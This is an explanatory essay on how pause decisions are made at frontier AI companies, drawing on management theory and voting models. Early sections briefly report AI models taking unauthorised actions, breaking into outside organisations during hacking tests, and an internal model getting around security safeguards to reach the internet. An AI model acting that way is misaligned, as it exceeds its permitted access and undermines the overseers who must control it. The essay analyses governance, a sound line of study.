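# Founder and chief-executive dominance in frontier AI company decisions

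## What a pause decision is and who could make one

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on his personal website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security first. It is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic would have gone ahead under someone else, and the same uncertainty applies to every company that builds AI at this level.

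Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as "frontier" models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have their own families of models. In 2026 several of these models did things that nobody had asked for. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, most of them during tests of the models' hacking skills. Calls to slow down grew louder. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) points out that in the United States the states have so far led on AI regulation. Federal limits on the pace of development are still a proposal, so for now the companies mostly set their own pace.

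A pause decision is a company's choice to delay, stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of an AI model on safety grounds. Delays caused by a shortage of computer chips or a poor product are not pause decisions, though they can look identical from the outside.

### Four decisions under one name

Companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The company then usually applies reinforcement learning, setting the model tasks in artificial environments and rewarding success. Staff then test the model and often use it inside the company. Customers get it later, sometimes much later. A company can hold back at any of these points, and headlines tend to call any such decision a "pause".

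A company can decline to start a training run, as Anthropic did in November. This changes nothing outside the company, so the public depends on the company's word. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A commenter there asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a normal gap between runs. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would tempt somebody inside to expose it. That may be right, but only people who know the training schedule could expose it.

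A pause decision can stop training that is already under way. After Claude models took unauthorised actions earlier in 2026, Anthropic halted some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the public learned of this from a company blog post, by which time most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Lotz reported that OpenAI held up training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Such stops are often partial. Anthropic suspended some training environments and kept others running. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which restricted testing but not training.

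A company can also finish a model and limit what its own staff do with it. This matters because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and many researchers fear recursive self-improvement, in which models design better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested as a general rule for significantly more powerful models. Of the four decisions, this one is probably the hardest to check from outside, because the model exists and the computers are busy either way, and the only difference is who uses the model and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised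 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credited the companies for letting evaluators in but complained that they had not granted the full access they promised.

Withholding release is the decision outsiders are most likely to notice. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, and people who had expected the model could see that it did not arrive. If a company shelves a model it never disclosed, customers are not expecting it and so will not notice its absence.

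The coverage of Amodei's essay shows how easily these decisions can be confused. Nolan's headline was about the release of a model, while her article described a delay in training it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, described the essay's pause in general release, later start to training and 14-day wait, and added that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. So "Anthropic has paused" could be true of one activity and false of another in the same week. A company can also slow down without making any of the four decisions. Amodei said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

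### Who may dismiss whom

A chief executive runs a company from day to day, hiring senior staff, dividing up the budget and making any decisions that the company's rules do not reserve for someone else. The board of directors is a small group that appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The shareholders, who own the company, normally elect the directors and can vote them out. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to win those elections without other shareholders' support.

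In an ordinary company, the owners can remove the board and the board can remove the chief executive. When the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, the directors can still legally dismiss him, but they know he can use his votes to replace them. Some companies also issue shares that carry extra votes, so founders can sell most of the company and still control it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's commercial business has been since October 2025. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In practice, this lets them accept lower profits for the sake of safety and defend the choice legally by citing the company's purpose. The status does not require them to pause anything, and it does not determine who inside the company decides.

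Both companies have added a body that ordinary companies lack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explained that an independent trust may appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company. He added that Anthropic's founders together keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Formally, a board that the founders did not choose could dismiss Amodei, and the foundation's appointees could dismiss Altman. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

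### The leaders

Seven people come up repeatedly in arguments about who could stop a frontier model.

- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive.
- Dario Amodei led work on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI before he broke away and co-founded Anthropic, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and now runs Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini.
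- Sundar Pichai, to whom Hassabis answers, is chief executive of Google and of its parent company, Alphabet. He joined Google as an employee in 2004 and founded neither.
- Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and is its chief executive, its chairman and its controlling shareholder.
- Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, having been one of the founders of OpenAI eight years earlier.
- Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the backing of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that he had also co-founded.

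Pichai is the only one of the seven who rose purely as a hired manager. Hassabis falls in between, since he founded the laboratory but not the company that owns it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. It is therefore not obvious who at Google counts as "the leader" in a decision to pause.

### A test for whether one person decides

People often say that a company's choice "comes down to" its boss. One way to make that claim precise enough to check is to ask whether the decision would change under a different leader, with everything else the same. For example, would Anthropic still have put off the training run if it had entered November with the same models, rivals, staff, directors and bank balance but a different chief executive?

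Whether a pause decision depends on the leader will usually be a matter of degree. It depends on the leader to the extent that the probability of a pause would be different if a replacement led the company in the same circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company would pause with probability 0.9 under one leader and 0.1 under the other. The decision would then be close to personal. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the leader would matter a little, but other factors would mostly determine the decision.

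The result depends heavily on who *M* is. A chief executive drawn at random from the population would change nearly everything, so that comparison tells us little. The sensible comparison is with people who could plausibly hold the job, such as a co-founder, a successor the board would accept, or the head of a rival laboratory. The result varies even among these people. A co-founder who shares Amodei's outlook might well have made the same choice in November, which would suggest that the belief belongs more to a group at Anthropic than to Amodei alone.

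Holding "everything else" fixed is also awkward, because a founder helped to make it. Amodei and his co-founders hired the early staff, set the company's purpose and took part in choosing the first trustees. Replacing the leader on the morning of the decision leaves all of that in place, so it measures only his effect that day. We would measure much more by replacing him at the company's founding, but it's very hard to imagine what Anthropic would then have been. The later replacement is the useful one for studying a pause decision, though it will understate a founder's total influence.

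Almost any chief executive would shut down a model that was plainly attacking hospitals, and almost none would shut down one that showed no sign of danger. The test can therefore detect a leader's influence only in the uncertain cases between those two.

Dominance is the degree to which one leader can settle a company's decision against the wishes of other senior people. It is separate from how much difference the leader makes to the outcome. A dominant leader may make no difference to a particular decision because, given the facts, any replacement would have made the same choice. A leader with little dominance may make a large difference by casting the deciding vote in an evenly split committee.

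The test also separates making a decision from announcing it or signing it off, which outsiders often confuse. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote "We recently decided" and did not name who took part. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day, is signed by Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI itself. A formal right of approval is only somewhat better evidence of who decided than a byline is. OpenAI's safety policy leaves the final judgement on release to the chief executive or someone he designates, after an internal advisory group has made its recommendation. If he always follows the group, his approval does not affect the outcome. At Anthropic even the formal position is unclear, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer such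 choices to the board.

### Three rival answers

One answer is that the leader decides. If so, different people in similar circumstances should choose differently, and a leader's change of mind should come before a change in the company's conduct. The order of events at Anthropic is consistent with this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that he had "become convinced" that the risks called for more prudence, and about two months later the company delayed its run. In the November essay he went further and promised that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi objected that Amodei gave no reason to think he would recognise that moment if it came. This objection is strongest if the promise depends on one person's judgement. Altman has raised a related worry about the whole industry. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT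 Turns 4* reports that he listed power concentrating in a single person or company among the ways AI could go very badly.

The situation may decide instead, if competition, money and events leave so little room that any plausible chief executive would do much the same. That would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, under two very different men, both cut back training within a few weeks of each other after their models had misbehaved. Both companies also stress the disadvantages of slowing down. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even his change of mind in September fits this explanation, since one of the reasons he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which anybody in his position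 would have seen. The replacement test is whether anybody in his position would also have been moved by it. One piece of evidence against this explanation is Amodei's statement that no incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind the November delay.

A wider group may instead make the decision, including senior colleagues, researchers, directors, investors and perhaps officials. The leader may then agree with the group, follow it reluctantly, or be overridden. An override is a decision by a board, staff, investors or a public authority that reverses or blocks what the leader wanted. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence that a wider group decides, because the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, although they may have persuaded Altman rather than outvoted him.

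Each answer also has to account for pauses that never happened. Outsiders know about OpenAI researchers' objections to GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the company acted on them. If Altman had heard the objections and released the model anyway, there might have been no announcement. A leader who refuses a pause that everyone around him wants is at least as dominant as one who imposes a pause.

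## Management theory on when a leader's character shapes a company's choices

Hambrick and Mason (1984) argued in *Upper Echelons* that a company's choices reflect the experiences, values and personalities of its top managers, an idea now called upper echelons theory. They expected managers' backgrounds to predict a company's choices and performance only partially. In the early 1980s, management researchers usually thought leaders had little influence. Strategy scholars explained what companies did by their industries and competitors, and some sociologists held that organisations change too slowly for any manager to steer them.

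Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, explain that managers face more information than anyone could absorb, much of it ambiguous, so they cannot calculate the best course. They rely instead on mental shortcuts and past experience, which differ from one manager to the next.

### From a test result to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an unreleased model. In 3 of 200 runs, the model finds and uses the password to a computer that the testers had told it to leave alone. Some of the testers think the model ignored the instruction to finish its task. Others think the instruction was badly worded. Their report goes to the chief executive, who has to decide whether to release the model on schedule.

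The result has to reach the chief executive before it can influence him. Managers see only part of what happens in a company, because their habits and interests determine where they look. A chief executive who reads test transcripts at weekends might learn of the three runs the same day. Another, who spends the week with customers and investors, might see only a chart showing that the model passes 98.5% of its runs.

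Managers also take in only part of what they look at, which Hambrick and Mason called selective perception. Both chief executives may have the full report, but one reads the appendix about the password, while the other studies the comparison with a rival's model and skims the rest.

The chief executive then has to interpret what he has noticed. Someone who has seen several alarming results turn out to be faults in the test will suspect another fault, while someone who has dealt with a real break-in may treat the same three runs as an early warning. The evidence fits both readings, so neither is being careless.

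The last step is the choice. Bekos and Chari separate a manager's knowledge and assumptions about the future from his values, the principles he uses to rank options. Suppose both chief executives conclude that there is a 5% chance of the model doing something similar at a customer's site. One may still delay and the other release because they have different risk attitudes and so weigh possible losses against possible gains differently. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the leader thought the danger unlikely or thought the risk worth taking.

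Hambrick and Mason described the process as "a screen between the situation and the eventual perception of it". The screen would matter much less if the model had used the password in 180 of 200 runs.

The theory does not straightforwardly support the idea that one person decides. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than the chief executive alone, because chief executives normally share decisions. Later researchers have found that many top teams barely work as teams, with each manager dealing separately with the chief executive. A pause decision might reflect the personalities of the chief executive and the heads of research and safety, but not that of the finance chief.

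Boards often choose a chief executive because he already favours the strategy they want, and in that case his character did not produce the strategy. This applies more to a hired manager such as Pichai than to a founder, whom no board picked, but it complicates the replacement test for founders too. If Anthropic's directors would appoint only a successor as cautious as Amodei, the company's caution would outlast him.

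Researchers rarely measure the screen directly. Executives seldom take psychological tests, so Hambrick and Mason proposed using stand-ins such as age, education and career background. They conceded, in a passage quoted in *How influential is experience*, that this bypassed "some important but complex psychological issues". Such stand-ins can reveal tendencies across hundreds of companies but are nearly useless for seven people. Knowing that Amodei was a researcher and Altman a start-up investor does not let us predict which of them would release the model.

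### Discretion and the pressure of work

Two decades later, in *Upper echelons theory* (2007), Hambrick reviewed two refinements of the theory that concern when a leader's character should matter most. One is managerial discretion, the range of actions open to a leader. The other is job demands, or how hard the executive finds the job.

Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed the idea of discretion, meaning how much room an executive has to act, in 1987 to settle a dispute over how much executives matter. In *Managerial Discretion*, Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler describe it as a bridge between scholars who think executives drive results and those who think other forces restrain them. Both camps can be right about different companies, because some executives have plenty of room and others hardly any. Hambrick and Finkelstein traced discretion to the industry, the organisation and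 the person.

Leaders have more discretion in fast-growing industries, because a company with money coming in can afford experiments and mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in its latest quarter, up from $787 million a year earlier. A company growing that fast can probably survive a six-week delay. Leaders also have more discretion in fields such as AI safety, where nobody knows for certain which methods work, because colleagues find it hard to prove a leader wrong. Bekos and Chari cite a comparison in which top managers' characteristics influenced changes of strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas.

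Rivals, computing contracts and governments all limit a leader's discretion. A long pause could use up the few months' lead a company might have. Companies commit to buying computing power years in advance and have to pay whether or not they train anything on it, although they can use the spare chips to serve customers or run safety tests. A government could forbid a release, or press a company to continue for fear of falling behind another country.

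These arguments are compatible because a leader's discretion depends on the action. A leader may be free to enter a new market or double the research budget and still find it very difficult to stop training for a year. Leaders in this industry seem to have a lot of freedom to speed up, some to pause briefly and very little to pause for long.

**The organisation.** Old, large companies have settled routines that a leader cannot easily break, so young companies such as DeepSeek and xAI should give their leaders more room than Google does. Ponomareva et al. (2019) argue that directors who control strategy closely leave managers less latitude, which limits self-serving behaviour but wastes some of the managers' expertise. Staff also constrain leaders, since researchers who dislike a decision can usually find another job.

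Two leaders in identical circumstances may have different amounts of discretion, because one thinks of more options or is better at persuading others to accept them. Several companies could presumably have chosen a six-week delay in 2026, but somebody had to see it as a real option and persuade colleagues and investors. Discretion is therefore hard to hold constant in the replacement test, because some of it leaves with the leader.

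*Executive job demands* (Hambrick, Finkelstein and Mooney, 2005) added job demands to the theory. An executive with time to study a problem thoroughly should make a choice that fits the facts fairly closely, while one under heavy pressure takes shortcuts, so his choice reflects his own habits and convictions. The 2005 paper defined job demands by how difficult the executive feels the job to be, whereas *Executive Job Demands and Firm Innovation* (Zhu, Jia and Li, 2022) defines them as features of the job that require sustained effort. Amodei's job demands must have been high on either definition in the autumn of 2026, when he was preparing a stock market listing while his company's models were misbehaving.

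### Four kinds of power

Discretion is the range of choices that outside conditions leave open to a company's leader. To shape the company's choices, a leader also needs power over the people around him, and he can have one without the other. A chief executive whom no colleague dares to contradict may still be unable to pause development if investors would cut off funding.

Finkelstein (1992), in *Power in Top Management Teams*, distinguished four kinds of executive power, proposed ways to measure executives' power, and assessed those measures with data on 1,763 top managers in three industries. A 1991 version of the paper focuses on the small inner circle that usually sets policy in a large company, however many officers the company has.

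Structural power comes from a person's formal position, such as Pichai's over Hassabis. Ownership power comes from holding shares, or from being a founder or a founder's relative. Zuckerberg has so much of it that Meta's directors could not expect to keep their seats after a serious quarrel with him. Expert power comes from being able to handle problems the company depends on solving. Prestige power comes from a reputation outside the company that brings in money, allies and the benefit of the doubt.

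Amodei has more of some kinds of power than others. The Next Web relayed a report that he owns only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. His six co-founders each hold about the same. The seven founders hold their voting majority jointly, so Amodei cannot use it against the other six. His structural power is also less secure than it looks, because the independent trust can appoint most of the board. His expert power is probably greater than Zuckerberg's or Altman's, because he led the work on GPT-3 and can argue with his researchers about what a test result means.

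Hassabis has expert power and, as a winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, great prestige, but he works inside a company that others control. Pichai holds the highest formal position at Google but lacks a founder's votes. Finkelstein's list of the dimensions of power may be incomplete outside the United States. *Top Management Team Power in China* adds three more for Chinese companies, including political connections, and these could matter as much to Liang at DeepSeek as his shareholding does.

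Expert power deserves more weight in pause decisions than in most business decisions, because very few directors can judge for themselves whether a model's behaviour in a test is dangerous. By contrast, a director who knows nothing about cars can still see that a carmaker's sales are falling.

### A veto the board cannot use

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board may have formal authority while the chief executive has real authority.

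In their model, a board and its chief executive each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The board succeeds with probability *E* and the chief executive with probability *e*. If the board succeeds, it picks its favourite project whatever he recommends. If it fails, it approves his proposal, because a project he likes will probably do the company some good and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. The chief executive therefore picks the project with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With invented values of 0.2 for *E* and 0.9 for *e*, he picks it 72% of the time, even though the board always has the right to overrule him.

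The board also chooses how hard to look. It keeps looking until

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *B* is the value to the board of its favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value it can expect from the chief executive's favourite, and *g*′(*E*) is the cost of looking a little harder. The left-hand side is what the board gains by knowing for itself rather than trusting him. If *e* is 0.9 and *α* is also 0.9, the gain is only 0.19*B*. If *α* drops to 0.3, it is 0.73*B*. So directors with an able chief executive whose aims they share will sensibly investigate very little. Aghion and Tirole assume that the board knows *α*. Real directors have to estimate it, partly from what the chief executive tells them, which is why OpenAI's board treated Altman's alleged lack of candour as grounds for dismissing him in 2023.

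Several of the model's extensions bear on pauses:

- Urgent decisions get less scrutiny. When a product will soon be out of date, waiting for a proper investigation costs more, so the board is likelier to approve the proposal after a brief look.
- A veto can reduce what the board hears. A chief executive whose aims differ from the board's, and who is confident of his own information, does better if the directors stay ignorant, since well-informed directors might overrule him.
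- Reversing a project that has already started can be expensive. A board in that position will step in only if it expects the loss from carrying on to be larger still.

Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if the chief executive has evidence others can verify, an uninformed board can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it is not one of the harmful options. A test log that an outside evaluator can check is such evidence, but a chief executive's assurance that the safeguards are good enough is not. Directors who know the business also help. *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure* cites evidence that companies with directors from related industries cope better with shocks to their own industry.

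A lot also depends on what happens if nobody acts. In the theoretical model, nothing goes ahead if all sides are ignorant, much as when a company needs the board's approval to release an AI model. But a training run continues until somebody stops it, so it is more likely to carry on when all sides are ignorant.

The same logic applies lower in the company. A chief executive with many other problems may have no independent view of the password test, and he will then approve whatever the safety team recommends. This conflicts with the argument about job demands, because Hambrick expected overload to make decisions more personal, while Aghion and Tirole expected an overloaded superior to lose control to subordinates. Perhaps both are right in different circumstances. If the staff agree, a busy leader can accept their recommendation without much thought. If they are split, as the testers were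 over the password, he has to choose quickly and rely mostly on his own convictions.

### Theories in which leaders matter little

*Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) sorts theories of organisations partly by whether they treat human action as free or as determined by circumstances. Upper echelons theory belongs to the first group, while the two main theories opposed to it broadly belong to the second.

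In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman borrowed from biology to argue that organisations are under strong pressure to stay as they are, so an industry changes mainly because some organisations die and others replace them. If this holds for AI, leaders can choose whatever they like, but companies whose leaders pause development too often would lose customers, researchers and investors. The surviving leaders would look alike because competition had removed the others.

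The argument from competitive selection is weaker for AI than for restaurants, which open and close by the thousand. The few frontier companies are mostly young and have very rich backers, so competition has had little time to remove any of them. But selection may have happened earlier. A researcher who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build would probably never have raised the money to start one of these companies, so comparing Altman with Amodei leaves such people out.

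In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), a work of institutional theory, DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations on which a company depends. Mimetic pressure leads companies that are unsure what to do to copy their peers. Normative pressure comes from professionals with similar training, who bring the same standards to each employer. All three seem plausible among frontier AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and AI researchers often move between the companies.

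The two sides disagree most sharply about uncertainty. Hambrick and Finkelstein argued that when it is unclear which methods work, leaders have more room to follow their own judgement. DiMaggio and Powell thought uncertainty would lead them to copy other organisations. Both could happen within one company, since a confident leader might use the freedom and a nervous one might copy. It would then take an unusual leader to be the first to pause development, but a more ordinary one could follow.

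### Predictions that later evidence can test

Upper echelons theory becomes impossible to refute if we attribute a leader's decision to pause to his character and his failure to pause to a lack of discretion. To avoid this, we have to judge how much discretion he had before looking at what he did. The theories then lead to several predictions.

1. If character matters, companies in similar situations should behave differently under different leaders, and a company's conduct should change after its leader does. The differences should be largest when the evidence of danger is ambiguous. If the environment decides, a new leader should soon end up making much the same choices as the old one.

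2. Powerful leaders should produce more varied results, in both directions. Nothing in upper echelons theory implies that founders are more cautious or more reckless than hired managers. An average that shows no difference between the two groups could therefore hide a large effect.

3. If companies imitate each other, pauses should come in clusters and take similar forms, and some should occur at companies that have had no incident of their own. Clusters alone prove little, because several companies may simply have discovered the same danger at once.

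4. On Aghion and Tirole's account, boards should overrule leaders mainly when directors have information that did not come from the leader, and rarely when a decision is urgent. A low count of overrides does not show that leaders always get their way. Aghion and Tirole point out that people who expect to lose often do not make the proposal at all, so a leader who knows his board would block a release may never ask for it.

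5. A leader's personal views should matter more when his senior staff disagree among themselves than when they are united. If leaders regularly reject unanimous advice to pause, then real authority lies with them and the staff's expertise counts for little.

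## A worked model of a pause decided by one person, a vote or a veto

The chief executive with the ambiguous password test faces something like a bet. If he continues, the company gains 1 if all goes well and loses *L* if it goes badly, which he thinks will happen with probability *p*. Pausing yields 0. Only the size of the loss relative to the gain matters, so the units are arbitrary.

On average, continuing is worth (1 − *p*) − *pL*. A risk-neutral leader, who looks only at this average, pauses when it is negative, which means when

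*p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

Suppose the gain from continuing would be 1 and the loss would be 9, so the threshold for pausing is a 10% chance of the loss. A leader who puts the danger at 5% expects to gain 0.5 by continuing, so he continues. A leader who puts it at 25% expects to lose 1.5, so he pauses. Both follow the same rule and differ only in their estimates of the danger.

Experts do disagree on this scale. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries racing to build superintelligence, cites survey data in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, and the danger from one training run is presumably much smaller. Some company leaders have also publicly stated probabilities, but the number a leader gives in an interview may not be the one they use to make a decision.

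### Belief or risk attitude

Leaders also differ in their attitudes to risk. If a leader multiplies every loss by a weight *w*, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *wL*). At *w* = 0.25 the threshold is about 31%, so the leader whose estimate is 25% also continues. At *w* = 2 it is about 5%, and the leader whose estimate is 5% is almost indifferent between continuing and pausing.

An outsider who sees a pause can therefore conclude only that *w* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(*pL*). If *L* = 9, the leader's *p* could be 25% with a *w* of 0.4, or 5% with a *w* of 2.5. Even an outsider who knew *p* could not separate *w* from *L*, because only their product affects the decision. A leader who expects a moderate loss and gives it a high weight can make the same choices as one who expects a severe loss and gives it a low weight.

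Beliefs also depend on evidence. Suppose a leader starts with a 10% estimate of danger, then sees the result of a test that gives a warning in 60% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises his estimate to 25%, and no warning lowers it to about 5%. The two leaders above could therefore be the same person after different test results.

If his weight is between 1/3 and 2, he pauses when the test gives a warning and goes ahead when it doesn't. Below 1/3 he goes ahead despite a warning, and above 2 he pauses even without one. Replacing him with somebody whose weight is also between 1/3 and 2 would not change the decision. The range widens as the test becomes more reliable.

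### Three people and four rules

Now suppose three people each study the evidence separately. Each votes to pause with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If the danger is real, a majority votes to pause with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. If any one of them can stop the company, it continues only when all three miss the danger, so it pauses with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%.

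| Rule | Pauses, real danger | Pauses, false alarm | Real danger, leader never votes to pause | Real danger, leader always votes to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 10.4% | 36% | 84% |
| Any one of three can stop | 93.6% | 48.8% | 84% | 100% |
| All three must agree to stop | 21.6% | 0.8% | 0% | 36% |

A majority vote makes both kinds of error less often than one person does. The veto catches nearly every danger but also stops almost half of the harmless projects.

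The last two columns are a crude version of the replacement test, in which an extreme leader decides with two ordinary colleagues. Under majority rule, replacing a leader who never votes to pause with one who always does raises the chance of a pause by 48 percentage points. A veto restrains a reckless leader quite well, since his colleagues still stop 84% of real dangers without him, but it doesn't restrain a cautious leader, who can stop whatever he likes.

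*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a formula for the best number of votes. The formula depends on how likely the danger is after each possible count of warnings. If the group starts with a 10% estimate of the danger, one warning out of three lowers it to about 8%, and two raise it to 33%. If the group's threshold for pausing is 10%, it should pause on two warnings, so majority rule is best. If it weighs losses twice as heavily, the threshold falls to about 5% and one warning is enough. Whoever writes the voting rule therefore builds a risk attitude into it, and may do so years before anybody runs the test.

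It also matters whether people are voting to start something or to stop it. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging fallible judges. In a "hierarchy" a project needs every judge's approval, and in a "polyarchy" any judge can approve it alone. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that requiring everyone's approval is equivalent to giving everyone a veto.

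If a company needs three signatures to release an AI model, any one of the three signers can stop the release, and the company catches 93.6% of real dangers. If it needs the same three signatures to halt a training run, all three must agree to stop, and it catches only 21.6%. The same three people could therefore be good at blocking dangerous releases and poor at stopping dangerous training runs.

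The 93.6% is probably too high, because people adjust to the rules. Sah and Stiglitz found that judges should set a stricter standard when their approval is final than when they know somebody else will check. A member of a veto committee may approve a doubtful case because they expect a colleague to object, and the colleague may be doing the same.

### Seats without independent judgement

These figures assume that the three people make up their own minds. If the other two instead wait to hear the leader's view and vote the same way, the committee pauses exactly when he would have paused alone, whether it uses a majority vote, vetoes or a unanimity rule, so the figures are 60% and 20% under every rule.

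A board of fifteen that copies its chief executive performs like one person, while five independent people voting by majority would catch 68% of real dangers and raise false alarms in only 6% of harmless cases. If each of the leader's two colleagues copies him only half of the time, a majority vote still catches just 61.2% of real dangers and raises false alarms in 17.6% of harmless cases. That is a quarter of the improvement over the leader deciding alone that two independent colleagues would bring.

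The idea that groups judge better than individuals goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If voters judge independently and each does better than chance, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that these two conditions are in tension. At an AI company, directors who learn about AI from the chief executive become better judges of a test result but also more likely to make his mistakes.

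Copying the leader is sometimes sensible. A leader who catches 80% of real dangers and raises false alarms 10% of the time does better on both counts than a majority vote of three ordinary colleagues. This is the best argument for letting an expert founder decide, but his colleagues would need a way to know that he is that much better than they are.

A leader often chooses the people who vote, a problem that is harder to spot than copying. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) studies organisations in which a boss appoints his own successor and all the subordinates. Good bosses are more likely than bad ones to appoint good people. The paper finds that concentrating appointments in fewer hands leaves the average number of good managers unchanged but makes the number vary more.

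Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good boss makes a good appointment 80% of the time and a bad boss 40% of the time. In the long run, two managers appointed by separate bosses are both bad 11% of the time. If the same boss appoints both, they are both bad 15% of the time, and they are also more likely to both be good. Something similar may apply to Anthropic's seven founders, who chose to work with one another. It may apply less to the outside trustees who can appoint directors.

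Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2001), in *Fallible Executives, Centralization of Decision-Making and Corporate Performance*, tested a related prediction, that performance varies more where fewer people share the top decisions. They inferred who shared decisions from facts such as whether the chief executive was also the chairman or the founder. The more centralised companies had more variable returns. A shareholder who owns many companies might tolerate variable results, but they are much worse when a single mistake is irreversible. Sah makes this point about dictatorships, in which one bad ruler can do damage to a country that lasts long after he has gone.

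### The most optimistic company

If a dangerous AI model would harm people outside the company that built it, everybody is exposed as soon as one company continues. Preventing that harm requires every company to pause, however each one makes its decisions. If three companies are each run by one person who pauses for a real danger 60% of the time, as above, and they decide independently, all three would pause only 21.6% of the time.

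Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate therefore decides for the group, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

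In one of their examples, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, and AI companies' commercial reasons to continue make it worse.

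Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem occurs in reverse when anyone can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic person then decides. So a company with many vetoes will tend to stop too often, while an industry with many companies will tend to continue too often. These tendencies can offset each other. If each of three companies gave three people a veto, and all nine judged independently, all three companies would pause for 82% of real dangers and 12% of false alarms. But researchers move between AI companies and read the same papers, so the nine judgements are unlikely to be independent.

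One remedy in the paper is to let an arbitrary person, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. One person is as likely to err towards acting as against it, so the group no longer leans towards acting, but it has no protection against that person's mistakes. The paper favours a majority vote, which did better in its calculations. A dominant chief executive has the same role as the tallest person inside his own company. No one has that role across companies unless a government takes it on.

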